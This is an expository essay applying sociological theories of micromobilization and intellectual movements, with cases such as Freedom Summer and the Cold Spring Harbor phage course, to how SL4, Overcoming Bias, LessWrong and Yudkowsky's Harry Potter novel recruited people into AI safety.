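# How online forums, student groups and reading groups recruited people into AI safety

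## What a micromobilization context is

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the community of people who do this work, many of whom came from two neighbouring communities. Rationalists are the readers and writers who gathered from 2006 on around the blog Overcoming Bias, and later the web forum LessWrong, to study how to reason better. Effective altruists are members of a movement who try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. In a study of effective altruism as a form of philanthropy, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare its work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. Many effective altruists came to put risks from AI first, and according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain*, many people in AI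 safety arrived at their views by taking part in effective altruism.

The boundaries are loose, and people change what they call themselves. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes former effective altruists who now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". Scholars also disagree about how much the term AI safety should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a wide definition that includes any effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy. The people who ran the AI safety community's forums, clubs and courses mostly had a narrower focus on severe harm.

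Sociologists who study how new ideas win a following in science argue that a great deal depends on where people meet, not just on whether they read the arguments and find them convincing.

### Movements in science and scholarship

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, tried to explain why new disciplines, subfields and schools of thought arise and why some of them last. They borrowed much of their explanation from research on social movements. They studied scientific/intellectual movements, which are groups of people who work together to advance a research programme or way of thinking that others in their field resist. Resistance is part of the definition, since researchers whose ideas meet none don't need a movement. Concept Cartography's online glossary entry, *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)*, lists as examples the movements that grew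 into gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies.

The sociologists Frickel and Gross added further features of such movements, which Muehlhauser (2014) quoted in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for an AI safety research institute. A movement of this kind has a more or less coherent programme, its members organize, and it exists for a finite time. It is also political in the modest sense that its members want to change who gets attention, power and other scarce resources in a field. AI safety fits most of this description fairly well, but Frickel and Gross had in mind established intellectual fields with departments and journals, and much of AI safety grew up outside such fields.

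The theory comes down to four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field have complaints about the field's main tendencies.
2. A movement is more likely to succeed when conditions give its members access to key resources, such as research funding, jobs and prestige.
3. A movement is more likely to succeed the more access it has to micromobilization contexts, which are local sites where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits.
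4. A movement's success depends on how well its members present its ideas so that they speak to the concerns of people in the field.

All four propositions come with an "other things equal" clause, according to *R5* (2023), one reader's notes on the article. The clause is important to the proposition about access to recruits, because a movement with no money and unappealing ideas could have a member in every department in the country and still fail without disproving it. The proposition is only that if two movements have equally well-placed founders, the same funds and equally attractive ideas, the one with many more places to meet newcomers should win more often.

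### Sites of sustained contact

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary on the article, lists the two sociologists' examples of such places: laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. It also explains that an advocate of the movement who holds an influential position in one of these places can win over the other scholars there. According to the notes in *R5*, departments and laboratories matter most when they have links to graduate programmes.

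Graduate programmes are likely to matter because a doctoral student spends years near the same few professors and needs a topic, a supervisor and eventually a letter of recommendation. If one of those professors belongs to the movement, the student hears its ideas repeatedly, sees what good work in it looks like, and can begin a career in it without leaving the programme. A public lecture to five hundred strangers reaches far more potential recruits, but only for an hour.

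This reflects a general view of how science changes. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that the ones that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances to support them. He thinks people are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. Someone who accepts his view and studies a popular blog about AI risk will want to know what happened to its readers afterwards and whom they met.

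Frickel and Gross based their theory on case studies and deliberately included movements that failed, which is better than studying only successful ones. But they offered the four propositions as generalizations from those cases and did not test them on new cases. Muehlhauser called the propositions "merely a starting point". Frickel said in the interview that case studies do not yield general knowledge, and that he wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines and between countries. He had not yet worked out how to collect the data for a systematic count of movements over time. The follow-up work he listed mostly extended the theory. The article is still used in teaching and appears, for instance, on the University of Arizona's *Science Knowledge Innovation Reading List 2026*.

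*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* makes a different objection, that "general theory" is too grand a name. It argues that the article offers some generalizations about conditions that help or hinder movements, but has little on how particular institutions and networks worked in particular cases. That seems fair, and it is also a reason to examine one case closely.

The claim about access is also hard to test because access and success can each cause the other. A movement that is already winning gets its people hired into departments and invited to conferences, which gives it access to more recruits. Comparing winners and losers at the end therefore can't separate the two effects. Evidence about who had access early, before anyone knew which movements would succeed, would help.

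### Where the term came from

The term comes from the study of protest. "Micromobilization" already stood in the title of a 1986 article by David Snow and three colleagues, whose influence *The Emergence, Development, and Future of the Framing Perspective* (2014) reviews. Two years later McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, in *Social Movements*, a handbook chapter, made the micromobilization context their main link between two bodies of research that had little to do with each other. (Doug McAdam also applied the idea, in the same year, to volunteers for a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi.)

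Before 1970, most American sociologists explained protest by individuals' feelings of alienation, or of deprivation compared with some other group. A later generation looked instead at large-scale conditions, such as migration to cities, the growth of universities, or a government that had become vulnerable to pressure. McAdam and colleagues thought both explanations left a gap. In their view, large changes create an opportunity for protest, but people have to notice the opportunity and act on it, which they do together. They gave the example of the Boston Tea Party, whose rebels did not each take to the street separately and happen to meet on the way.

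So they argued that what matters most happens in between, in small groups. They defined a micromobilization context as a small group setting in which people jointly work out what is wrong and whom or what to blame, and are organized enough to do something about it. A trade union is the plainest example, but the group need not be political or formal. Civil rights organizers did much of their early work in black churches, and the four students whose demonstration in Greensboro set off the sit-in movement of 1960 had talked it through in one another's dorm rooms.

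### What people get from such a setting

Of the three things McAdam and colleagues list, they discuss a shared view of the problem, which they call collective attribution, at greatest length. People on their own tend to blame their troubles on their own failings. In a group, they find out that others have the same trouble and become readier to blame something outside themselves, such as a law or an employer. The group also gives them a ready-made outlook that a movement can build on, as the churches did.

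This part needs adjusting to fit AI safety, because a student who worries about advanced AI usually has no private trouble to reinterpret. The worry is about something that may happen to everyone, and it may well sound odd to the student's family. The group is more likely to offer reassurance that the worry is reasonable and a vocabulary for talking about it. This extends the 1988 argument, and someone could reasonably doubt it.

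Such a setting also has a rudimentary organization, with existing leaders, ways for people to reach each other, and roles that newcomers can fill. The chapter cites a failed property tax revolt in California, where the homeowners who might have joined had no existing network through which anyone could reach them quickly.

Then there are the personal rewards of belonging, for which the authors use the term solidary incentives. These bear on an old puzzle, the free-rider problem. If a movement wins something that everybody will enjoy, then a person who stays at home enjoys it too, so why turn up? AI safety is close to an extreme case, since whoever prevents a catastrophe prevents it for the people who did nothing as well. The proposed answer is that members of an existing group already get friendship and esteem from being in it. If taking part in the movement becomes part of what membership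 means, those rewards attach to the movement, and organizers don't have to invent new ones. (The same rewards could keep a person in the group who has stopped believing the arguments, which makes attendance a poor measure of conviction.)

The chapter uses a thought experiment to show how these things affect one person's decision. Two students are wondering whether to go to a campus rally against apartheid. One lives in a dorm and belongs to several political groups, while the other commutes and belongs to none. The student in the dorm is more likely to go, whatever the two think about South Africa. Drawing on a model by the social psychologist Bert Klandermans, the chapter explains that people's willingness to act depends on how many others they expect to join in, how much difference they think one more participant would make, and how likely they think the effort is to succeed if many take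 part. The student in the dorm has good reason to expect a crowd after hearing others say they are going, while the commuter has to guess how many people will come.

Such groups seldom sustain a movement for long. Many are just circles of friends or ad hoc committees, and McAdam and colleagues expected a surviving movement to build formal organizations that take over the recruiting. The vocabulary is also not entirely settled. Ward's *Social Movement Micromobilization* found that research on micromobilization still needed a clear definition, and built one from two separate lines of work, one on how organizations try to recruit and influence people and the other on the steps by which mobilization takes place.

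### Comparing one setting with another

The term's meaning changed somewhat when it moved from the study of protest to the study of science. In the 1988 chapter, the typical case is a group whose members already know each other, and the movement arises within the group or takes it over. In the 2005 theory, a movement's members meet possible recruits who may be strangers at first, and ties form through repeated contact. A web forum doesn't fit either description well. Its regular writers may come to know each other well over several years, but most of its readers never post and remain unknown to everyone else.

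Whether that matters depends on what contact is for. Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes (2023), in *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic*, distinguish two views of how scientists communicate. On the first, they only exchange information, so online communication could easily have replaced the meetings they lost when the pandemic stopped travel. On the second, communication is how people take on the ways of a scientific community, and meeting in person is harder to replace. The same question arises for AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study of the community, examines four mechanisms that developed and spread its ideas: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. These are strikingly different from the laboratories and departments of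 the 2005 theory, and none of them obviously requires two people to be in the same room.

Four questions help to compare settings as unlike as a blog, a student club and a week-long workshop.

Who is present matters because Frickel and Gross's mechanism requires an advocate with some standing to be where the recruits are. Undergraduates who meet to discuss a reading list can pass on ideas and make friends, but if no working researcher ever comes, nobody can tell them whether their first attempts at research are any good.

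In most studies of protest, people got to know each other before they were convinced. Someone who reads alone can become convinced first and then look for company. The order affects how much credit a setting deserves. A club that meets such a reader did not create their sympathy, but it may still turn them from a sympathizer into a participant, which could be the harder step.

Counting hours of contact alone is misleading, because how often people meet also matters. A weekend retreat and a weekly discussion group may involve the same number of hours, but the weekly group gives people time to develop doubts between meetings and raise them at the next one. A retreat probably makes for closer friendships, but people then need some other occasion to keep them up.

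*What position can a recruit move into?* According to the notes in *R5*, a scientific movement can succeed only if its members eventually get secure academic posts. A doctoral student in a sympathetic department can already see a route to one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who worried about existential risk from AI instead built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Members of the AI safety community now work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organizations, according to a talk abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. But a forum reader in 2008 had few positions to move into, and without one, even a convinced reader could do little more than keep reading, write for the forum or give money.

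## How earlier movements and sciences recruited in person, 1945–2005

Most of the evidence that personal contact brings people into movements comes from protest and religious groups. From the 1970s on, sociologists identified who had joined such groups, who had nearly joined, and whom these people had known beforehand. There is less research on how people enter scientific movements, but historians and participants have described one case in some detail, a summer course on viruses that began in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State.

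### Friends and strangers

In 1980 David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson published *Social Networks and Social Movements*, which examined how recruits had come into contact with a movement. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what sort of person joins. Snow and his colleagues combined their own data on religious and political groups with other researchers' figures, and distinguished recruits who joined through someone they knew from those the group had reached in public, for instance through a leaflet, a broadcast or a conversation with a stranger on the street. In most of the groups, roughly 60 to 90 per cent had joined through someone they knew.

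Hare Krishna was the exception, since most of its recruits had met devotees in public places. Snow and his colleagues explained that devotees moved into a temple and gave up most of their outside relationships, so they soon had few outside friends left to invite. The strangers who responded tended to have few commitments to hold them back. According to *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, researchers who study political movements still stress dense networks, while sociologists of religion stress that converts often lack a substantial network of their own.

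By 2014, researchers widely saw political mobilization as spreading mainly through personal networks, according to Walgrave and Wouters in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*.

The share of recruits who already had a friend in a group can mislead without the same figure for people who didn't join. If 80 per cent of members had a friend in the group before joining, but so did 80 per cent of the people who stayed away, having a friend there doesn't explain who joined. McAdam (2001), in *Beyond Structural Analysis*, made this objection to most studies of recruitment, including the ones he admired, because they start with people who are already active and ask how they got there. He quoted a fellow sociologist, Roger Gould, who compared finding that activists know other activists to observing that plague victims have met other plague victims.

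### Freedom Summer

McAdam had found a partial way around the problem. In the summer of 1964, civil rights organizations brought hundreds of volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, to Mississippi to register black voters and teach. Opponents murdered three civil rights workers that June. The volunteers' application forms survived, and in 1986 McAdam used them to compare 720 people who went to Mississippi with 241 who withdrew after being accepted.

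Everyone in this comparison had cared enough to apply, and had filled in the forms before the summer, so events in Mississippi could not have affected their answers. Those who went belonged to more organizations than the no-shows, had previously done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. But McAdam wrote that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" to the project than the no-shows, in a passage from his 1988 book that Milan's *Activism and social linkages* (2017) reproduces. He thought that people's attitudes dispose them to act and that their relationships put them in a position to do so.

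Free time also mattered. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals get involved in movements, reports that only 22 per cent of the volunteers had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10 per cent were married, and 2 per cent had children. About 90 per cent had already been active in a movement or civic organization.

That last figure shows how narrow the result is. McAdam's data explain only the final step, from applying to travelling south, among young people who were already sympathetic and mostly already organized. The data don't cover how students first became interested in civil rights, or what happened to those who would have gone if someone had told them about the project.

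The effect also depended on the campus. In *Social networks and social movements*, Fernandez and McAdam (1988) mapped how applicants from Wisconsin and Berkeley were connected through the organizations they belonged to, and tested whether a person's position in the network predicted who went. It did at Wisconsin, even after they allowed for differences in background, but not at Berkeley.

*Micromobilization* attributes the Berkeley result to the strong activist subculture there, which exposed students to the project and encouraged them to join, whatever clubs they belonged to. The chapter also covers a Dutch study by Hanspeter Kriesi, which found a similar pattern in a campaign against cruise missiles. Participants came in more often through the counterculture where local peace organizations were weak, and through organizations where the counterculture was weak. So the Berkeley result probably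 doesn't mean that contact was unimportant there. If nearly every applicant is surrounded by activists, a measure of who is better connected won't distinguish those who go from those who stay. A researcher who had studied only one of the two campuses would have drawn too general a conclusion from a clear result.

### Ties that hold people back

Knowing someone in a movement is not enough, since most people also know many others who are not in it. A student whose roommate is going to Mississippi may have parents who are frightened by the idea, and a boyfriend who thinks it is a waste of a summer. McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen took up this problem in 1993, in a further analysis of the Freedom Summer applicants. They concluded that the decision to take part depends on four things, which McAdam later set out again in *Beyond Structural Analysis*:

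- Someone makes a specific attempt to recruit the person.
- The person comes to see taking part as an expression of who they are, for example as a Christian or a socialist.
- The people who normally support that identity agree that it calls for taking part.
- Nobody on whom the person's other important identities depend objects strongly.

The authors thought recruitment was most likely to succeed when one close friend asked the person to join, connected joining with the person's identity and then supported the decision. They also found that earlier membership of activist organizations predicted later involvement only for people who had come to identify strongly with activism and had others around them who reinforced that identity.

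This is a better account than "people join because their friends do", and it explains some failures. But it is harder to test, because a researcher has to identify every important relationship in a person's life and find out what each of those people thought. It also doesn't explain how a movement starts, a problem McAdam himself raised. A new movement has no members to bring in their friends, so whoever starts it must have become interested in some other way.

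### Contact before conviction

Freedom Summer applicants believed in the cause before they had to decide whether to go. Ziad Munson, a sociologist at Lehigh University, found American anti-abortion activists who had taken part first and come to believe later. For his 2008 book, *The Making of Pro-life Activists*, he collected life histories from 82 activists in four parts of the country and interviewed people who held similar views but were not active. He concluded that commitment to an issue is often a consequence of activism rather than its cause.

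Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* (2010), a review of the book, reports that only 13 per cent of the activists were "self-starters", people whose moral convictions had led them to contact an organization on their own. Munson explained in Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* that almost one in four had once favoured legal abortion. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, gives his figures for activists' views at their first event as 23 per cent pro-choice and 20 per cent undecided, so about 43 per cent did not yet oppose abortion when they first attended.

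Munson divided the process into steps, according to a review in Commonweal. It usually starts at a turning point in someone's life, such as a move, a new job, a birth or a death in the family, when old routines have loosened. At about that time, the person runs into a member of the movement at work, at church or among friends. They go to a meeting or a protest, mostly for company. One woman in the study first attended a legislative hearing because her doctor urged her to. They form firm views only after that, and then start to take part regularly. People with strong anti-abortion views and settled lives rarely became active.

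Other interviews suggest that activists may misremember this order. *Micromobilization* reports on 34 women in a movement, of whom 8 had become involved on their own initiative, 13 through friends or acquaintances, 3 through husbands or boyfriends, and 10 through other relatives. Many said a change in their beliefs had brought them in, but for most of them that change came after they had met people in the movement.

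Kristin Luker found contrary evidence in an earlier study of the same conflict, a 1984 book based on interviews with activists on both sides of the abortion debate. Others had recruited most of the pro-choice activists, while the anti-abortion activists had more often sought out the movement themselves. The difference might be due to timing, since people who joined in the movement's early years had fewer members to invite them. That would fit McAdam's point about origins, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

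Daniel Cere, who wrote the *Commonweal* review, also thought Munson had treated a person's first activities too much as friendly company and had missed that they invite the person to identify with the group and its cause. If Cere is right, contact and persuasion are not separate stages, because a newcomer makes friends and hears arguments at the same first meeting. An interviewer years later can hardly separate the two.

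Munson's result is still the strongest evidence that people can have contact with a movement before they are convinced by it, but how far this applies to AI safety is doubtful. Nearly every American adult has heard of abortion and has at least vague feelings about it, and someone can hold a sign outside a clinic with no preparation. A newcomer to AI safety in 2010 had to take in a long and unfamiliar argument before they could take part. Reading may have to come earlier in a movement of that kind.

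### What networks do

Florence Passy, a Swiss political scientist, complained in 2001 that researchers kept finding an effect of social networks on recruitment without explaining it. Her *Socialization, Connection, and the Structure/Agency Gap* distinguished three functions that friends serve for a possible recruit at different times.

Networks shape what people care about, often years before they join anything. Someone who grows up among people who care about world poverty learns to notice it and to see it as a matter for political action. Later, networks connect people who already care to a particular opportunity, such as an organization that needs members. Close to the decision, they affect how risky people think taking part will be and how many others they expect to turn out, as with the student in the dorm who expected a crowd. Passy pointed out that these estimates change quickly, while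 values and identities are fairly stable.

Written material could clearly do some of the recruiting. Passy did not assume that networks were the only way to socialize people into a political issue, and people can learn about a meeting from a newsletter without knowing anyone there. It is harder to see how a student could learn from a text which of her friends will attend.

Passy tested her account on the Bern Declaration, a Swiss organization that campaigned on development aid and related causes. She surveyed 646 randomly selected members and also collected life histories. The case is closer to AI safety than most because the members were campaigning for other people rather than over a grievance of their own. She also distinguished between members who only gave money, those who occasionally gave time, and those who gave it regularly. This distinction is useful because a movement may find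 it easy to recruit donors but hard to recruit workers.

But her survey, like Munson's interviews, relied on people's memories. Passy acknowledged that memories fade and that people reinterpret their past to fit their present. She defended the method by citing a study in which the Dutch researcher Coen van Rij interviewed trade unionists twice. Their attitudes towards the union were consistent in 92 per cent of cases. Asked what year they had joined, 46 per cent gave the same answer both times, and another 25 per cent were off by one year. Passy found this reassuring. But the results could also be a reason for caution, since more than half the members did not give the same year twice, and what first persuaded them to join is a much vaguer question.

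Some studies avoid the worst of these problems by starting with a whole population instead of the people who joined. In the Netherlands in the 1980s, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema asked a sample of residents about the planned deployment of cruise missiles. *Micromobilization* reports that 74 per cent opposed it and only 4 per cent went to a large demonstration against it. To go, people needed to have had contact with the peace movement, think that going would have some effect, know others who were going, and be free that day. Friends, relatives and neighbours influenced who intended to go more than peace organizations did.

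The two researchers later followed people who had said they would sign a petition against the missiles. After several months, 18.2 per cent had changed their minds, and 14.8 per cent of the rest had not signed. In total, about 30 per cent of the people who had said they would sign did not. Weak commitment partly explained both groups. Those who changed their minds also tended to lack support from the people around them, and those who stayed willing but never signed had little contact with people who signed.

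After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, local residents formed an organization to stop the plant from restarting. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13 per cent of the residents who agreed with its goals took part. Of the supporters who did not, 26 per cent did not know that the organization existed, 8 per cent said that nobody had invited them, and only 6 per cent disagreed with its tactics. Studies that interview only members leave these people out, and many of them might have joined after one conversation.

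### The phage course

People can join a protest after one conversation with a friend, but they need training before they can work as scientists. The phage group, one of the sources of molecular biology, is the best-known case of recruitment into a new science through a single regular gathering.

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. One particle enters a bacterium and about 200 come out half an hour later, which makes phages convenient for studying how living things copy themselves. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology, worked on them in the United States in the early 1940s with a few others, including Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey. From 1941 on he spent nearly every summer at Cold Spring Harbor, where a growing group joined him to do experiments and, more importantly, to talk.

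The field was too small and too scattered to make much progress. Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare their results. Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, under which everyone would concentrate on the same seven phages and a single strain of bacteria. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) describes the treaty and the summer course that he organized in 1945. The course ran for 26 successive years, and he was the principal instructor for the first three. He could organize it because the laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, had switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages and wanted others to do the same.

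The course was open to biologists, biochemists and physicists, and its students ranged from new postdoctoral researchers to eminent scientists. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, took it in 1947. Applicants for the first course needed some calculus and had to pass a test of their "facility in the processes of multiplication and division of large numbers". The test was also meant to show biologists, before they arrived, that Delbrück wanted their field to become quantitative. Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, describes the course and its successors as hands-on training in methods that let scientists answer questions they could not tackle before.

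According to *Blue Skies and Bench Space*, a history of research, the organizers wanted participants to leave as full members of the phage group, or at least as converts who understood the work. Participants also took home the group's experimental style and its ideas about how to have a good time.

People heard of the course in a way that fits the studies of protest. Karl Gordon Lark, later a geneticist, had an education but no clear direction when he visited Szilard's laboratory. Lark (2015) recalled in an oral history that Szilard decided he did not need a summer job and should take either this course or another in California. Lark wrote to Demerec, who had no paid work for him but passed his application to Mark Adams, who by then taught the course and accepted him a week later. Lark was eighteen, and washed dishes at the laboratory to pay his way. Szilard, an established scientist who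 knew both Lark and the field, had connected the two, much as a friend did for the volunteers who went to Mississippi.

Reading also played a part. Erwin Schrödinger's short book *What Is Life?* (1944) made Delbrück's early ideas about the gene widely known, and several physicists credited it with turning them towards biology. One of them, Seymour Benzer, read the book while working in physics and took the phage course in 1948, where he learned the techniques and met colleagues.

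More than 400 students took the course. Of about 130 who attended the first ten sessions, at least 30 became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Pollock (2004), in *Talking Science*, writes that the course trained many of the leaders of molecular genetics throughout the 1950s. Nearly one in four is a high rate for a summer course, but people who traveled to Cold Spring Harbor and took a mathematics test were probably already interested in the subject. There is no record of what similar scientists who never attended went on to do. The Academy's memoir concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed the interest its students arrived with.

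Delbrück also started annual phage meetings, which gave former students a reason to stay in touch. Eight people attended the first, in Nashville in 1947. From 1950 to 1981 the meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor, and hundreds of people attended. A newcomer could learn the methods one summer, go home to an ordinary department and come back the next year with results to show people who would understand them.

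The sociologist of science Nicholas Mullins used the phage group to study how a specialty grows. *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins 1972) traces the group from a few people who shared a problem, through a network in regular communication and then a tighter cluster of teachers and students, to an established field with its own jobs. In the later part of his model, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, students become successful in their own right, the work outgrows any one institution, and the cluster disperses. Most groups never get that far, and whether they do depends on having a research programme. By that standard, the phage course succeeded partly because its graduates had good experiments to do. Without that work, the course probably would not have produced a new field.

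### Why being in the same room might matter

Some scientists might have learned the phage group's protocols by mail. Randall Collins has a general theory of why people keep meeting when they could read instead. (He is not the Collins who studied scientific conferences during the pandemic.) In *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), he argued that a gathering has distinctive effects when people are physically together, can tell who belongs, attend to the same thing and share a mood. Each person notices that the others are absorbed and becomes more absorbed too. If the gathering goes well, they leave with a feeling of solidarity and what Collins calls emotional energy, a confidence and eagerness to act that fades after a while unless they meet again. The things they attended to together, such as a flag or a theory, come to symbolize the group.

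Collins had already applied this to intellectual life in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), where he traced how often important philosophers were pupils or personal acquaintances of other important philosophers. He noted that scholars still go to lectures even though they could get the same content faster from a text. He thought they go for things a text can't supply, including a sense of which questions currently matter and the ambition to work on them.

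The theory fits the phage group well, perhaps too easily. Emotional energy is hard to measure, and people who already love a subject are likely to leave any meeting about it in high spirits. The links between philosophers could also exist because talented students seek out famous teachers.

In *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements* (2012), John Parker and Edward Hackett studied the Resilience Alliance, a close-knit network of environmental scientists at the centre of a growing movement in their field. Its members met for short, intense periods in remote places, away from their usual duties. Parker and Hackett found that the friendship and excitement of these meetings helped the scientists produce creative work quickly and withstand outsiders' scepticism.

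The same closeness made members less likely to voice doubts about each other's ideas, and made doubts harder for the group to handle when somebody did raise them. A larger and more varied membership also threatened the intimacy that had made the early meetings so productive.

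## Recruiting through writing: Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2006

Delbrück could invite students to Cold Spring Harbor because it already had a laboratory and a few established scientists already worked on phages. In 2000, the study of risks from advanced AI had no such place and almost no paid researchers. The people interested in it lived far apart, and many first met by email.

### From a mailing list to a blog

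Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught American writer on AI, ran a mailing list called SL4. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling an idea about future technology is. Subscribers discussed superintelligent machines, threats to human survival, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. That July, Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

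Subscribers to such a list were already enthusiasts, but LessWrong's *history of less wrong* describes Yudkowsky's frustration with how many of them reasoned. He tried and failed to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should change a probability. He then largely stopped posting to do research himself. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required. He meant to continue until a self-sustaining culture existed, so that he could return to research while still finding and training new researchers.

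If that account is right, recruitment was part of the plan from the start. But the account comes from the community's own wiki, and people tend to remember their plans as more orderly than they were.

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, became the main writers of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) describes its theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite errors such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. The blog's own description, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*, lists psychology, economics, statistics and decision theory, and "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". A reader could follow the blog for its psychology or economics without having any opinion about superintelligence, which was hardly possible on SL4.

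### Why he wrote about reasoning

Yudkowsky told an interviewer in 2011 that he had spent a few years "beating my head against the wall trying to get other people involved". He then realized he had to go back and explain the basics, because people could not follow the advanced arguments without them. He joked that saving the world through AI research could never compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience knew some psychology.

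One finding he had in mind was scope insensitivity. The amount people will pay for a good cause hardly rises with the number of lives at stake, and in one well-known experiment they offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Another was the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a cause or a risk by the feeling it provokes. Someone who has learned to distrust both habits may at least hesitate before choosing the kittens.

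The argument about AI was also long. A reader had to accept that human intelligence is not the highest possible, then that minds could differ from ours far more than we differ from each other, and then that a machine able to rewrite itself would protect its existing goals. Yudkowsky illustrated the last step with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, a machine with bad goals would keep them. Yudkowsky admitted that this was informal and that he couldn't yet make it rigorous. Someone who hears only the conclusion, that a machine nobody has built may kill everyone, will probably think it absurd. In a 2007 post Yudkowsky used the term "inferential distance" for the number of steps between what a listener already believes and what the speaker wants to say.

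When Eliezer Yudkowsky opened the web forum LessWrong in early 2009, its rules included a request that users not discuss advanced AI for the first couple of months, so that the subject would not take over the new site.

Yudkowsky thought the strategy had worked. He said that by 2011 the Singularity Institute was growing faster and attracting more interesting people than before he began explaining the basics. But he was a founder judging his own project, and he had no way of knowing how the institute would have grown otherwise.

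Awkwardly, readers learned how to evaluate arguments from the person whose argument they would later have to evaluate. The lessons on bias came mostly from published psychology, and they did turn some readers against him. But he chose which errors to warn about, and he often warned against dismissing strange ideas too quickly. Readers who accepted this advice were easier to interest in a strange idea. More generally, the mathematician who interviewed him in 2011 was distressed that people with different visions of the future did most of their serious thinking in like-minded groups, which left each group more confident than an outsider would find reasonable.

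### From reader to author

LessWrong's first content was the essays Yudkowsky had posted almost daily on Overcoming Bias. He arranged them in thematic series to be read in a fixed order, which is why they are called the Sequences, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong. An edited volume, *Rationality: A–Z*, appeared later. In UnHerd, Tom Chivers, a journalist who wrote a book about the rationalists, called the Sequences the community's founding text.

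A serial of this kind does some of what a course does. Later parts build on earlier ones, and each new instalment gave readers in 2008 a reason to come back the next day. A serial can't correct a reader who misunderstands it, but the comments partly made up for that. Someone who commented that an intelligent machine would surely be kind might get several replies within hours, some linking to the essay that addressed the mistake, and one could come from Yudkowsky himself. Thousands of others could later learn from the correction without making the mistake in public.

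The forum ran on software modelled on Reddit, so users could vote each post and comment up or down. The votes determined what readers saw first and added up to a personal score called karma. A newcomer could watch for weeks to see which comments did well before writing one. People can also learn from votes to agree with the majority, and critics often accused the site of encouraging this. But for years one of its highest-scoring posts was a long criticism of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who advised people not to donate to the institute.

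Users also picked up a vocabulary. When the organizer of the 2023 reader survey asked which lesson people used most, the two most common answers, each from 14 people, were "making beliefs pay rent" and "I notice I am confused". The first means that your beliefs should let you predict what you will observe. The second means treating your own surprise as a sign that something you believe is false. People who know phrases like these can communicate faster and tell who else has done the reading.

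It is less clear whether readers learned the skills along with the words. *2012 Survey Results* (2012), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, reported a test of overconfidence. Respondents guessed the year of Thomas Bayes' birth and then estimated their chance of being within 20 years of it. Those who thought they had about an even chance were right 17 per cent of the time. Alexander called the results "atrocious", and about 210 long-standing members with good karma scores did no better. But the test was a single question, perhaps a bad one, and the previous year's results had been encouraging.

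In the same survey, about 46 per cent of respondents only read the site. Another 30 per cent had commented but never posted, 14 per cent had posted in the less formal discussion section, and 9 per cent had published in the main section. These figures must overstate participation among all readers, since someone who visits twice a year is unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire.

About three quarters of those who had posted in the main section had also taken the survey the year before, compared with about a quarter of those who only read. So people who posted tended to stay longer than people who only read. Writing may have attached people to the forum, or people who already felt attached may have been more likely to write.

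### The Harry Potter novel

In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, online in chapters. In the novel, an Oxford professor has raised Harry on science, and the boy arrives at the school of magic determined to find out by experiment how spells work. Yudkowsky used the story to teach many of the same lessons as the Sequences, but wrote little in it directly about AI. He signed it "Less Wrong" and mentioned the forum in one or two of his notes to readers.

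Alexander was one of many who doubted at the time that writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was a sensible use of time for almost the only person working full-time on AI safety. In a later passage, which a wiki reproduces under the book's title, he conceded that he had been completely wrong. Hundreds of thousands of people read the book, and about fifteen years after it began he was still meeting bright students at MIT whom it had drawn into AI safety. These are one well-connected writer's encounters, but the surveys support part of his account.

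In 2012, 22 per cent of respondents had found LessWrong through the novel, almost the same share as had come from Overcoming Bias. In 2013, nearly a quarter had. In 2024, nine years after its last chapter came out, the novel was still the most common answer, and 8 of the 42 respondents who had joined within the past year gave it.

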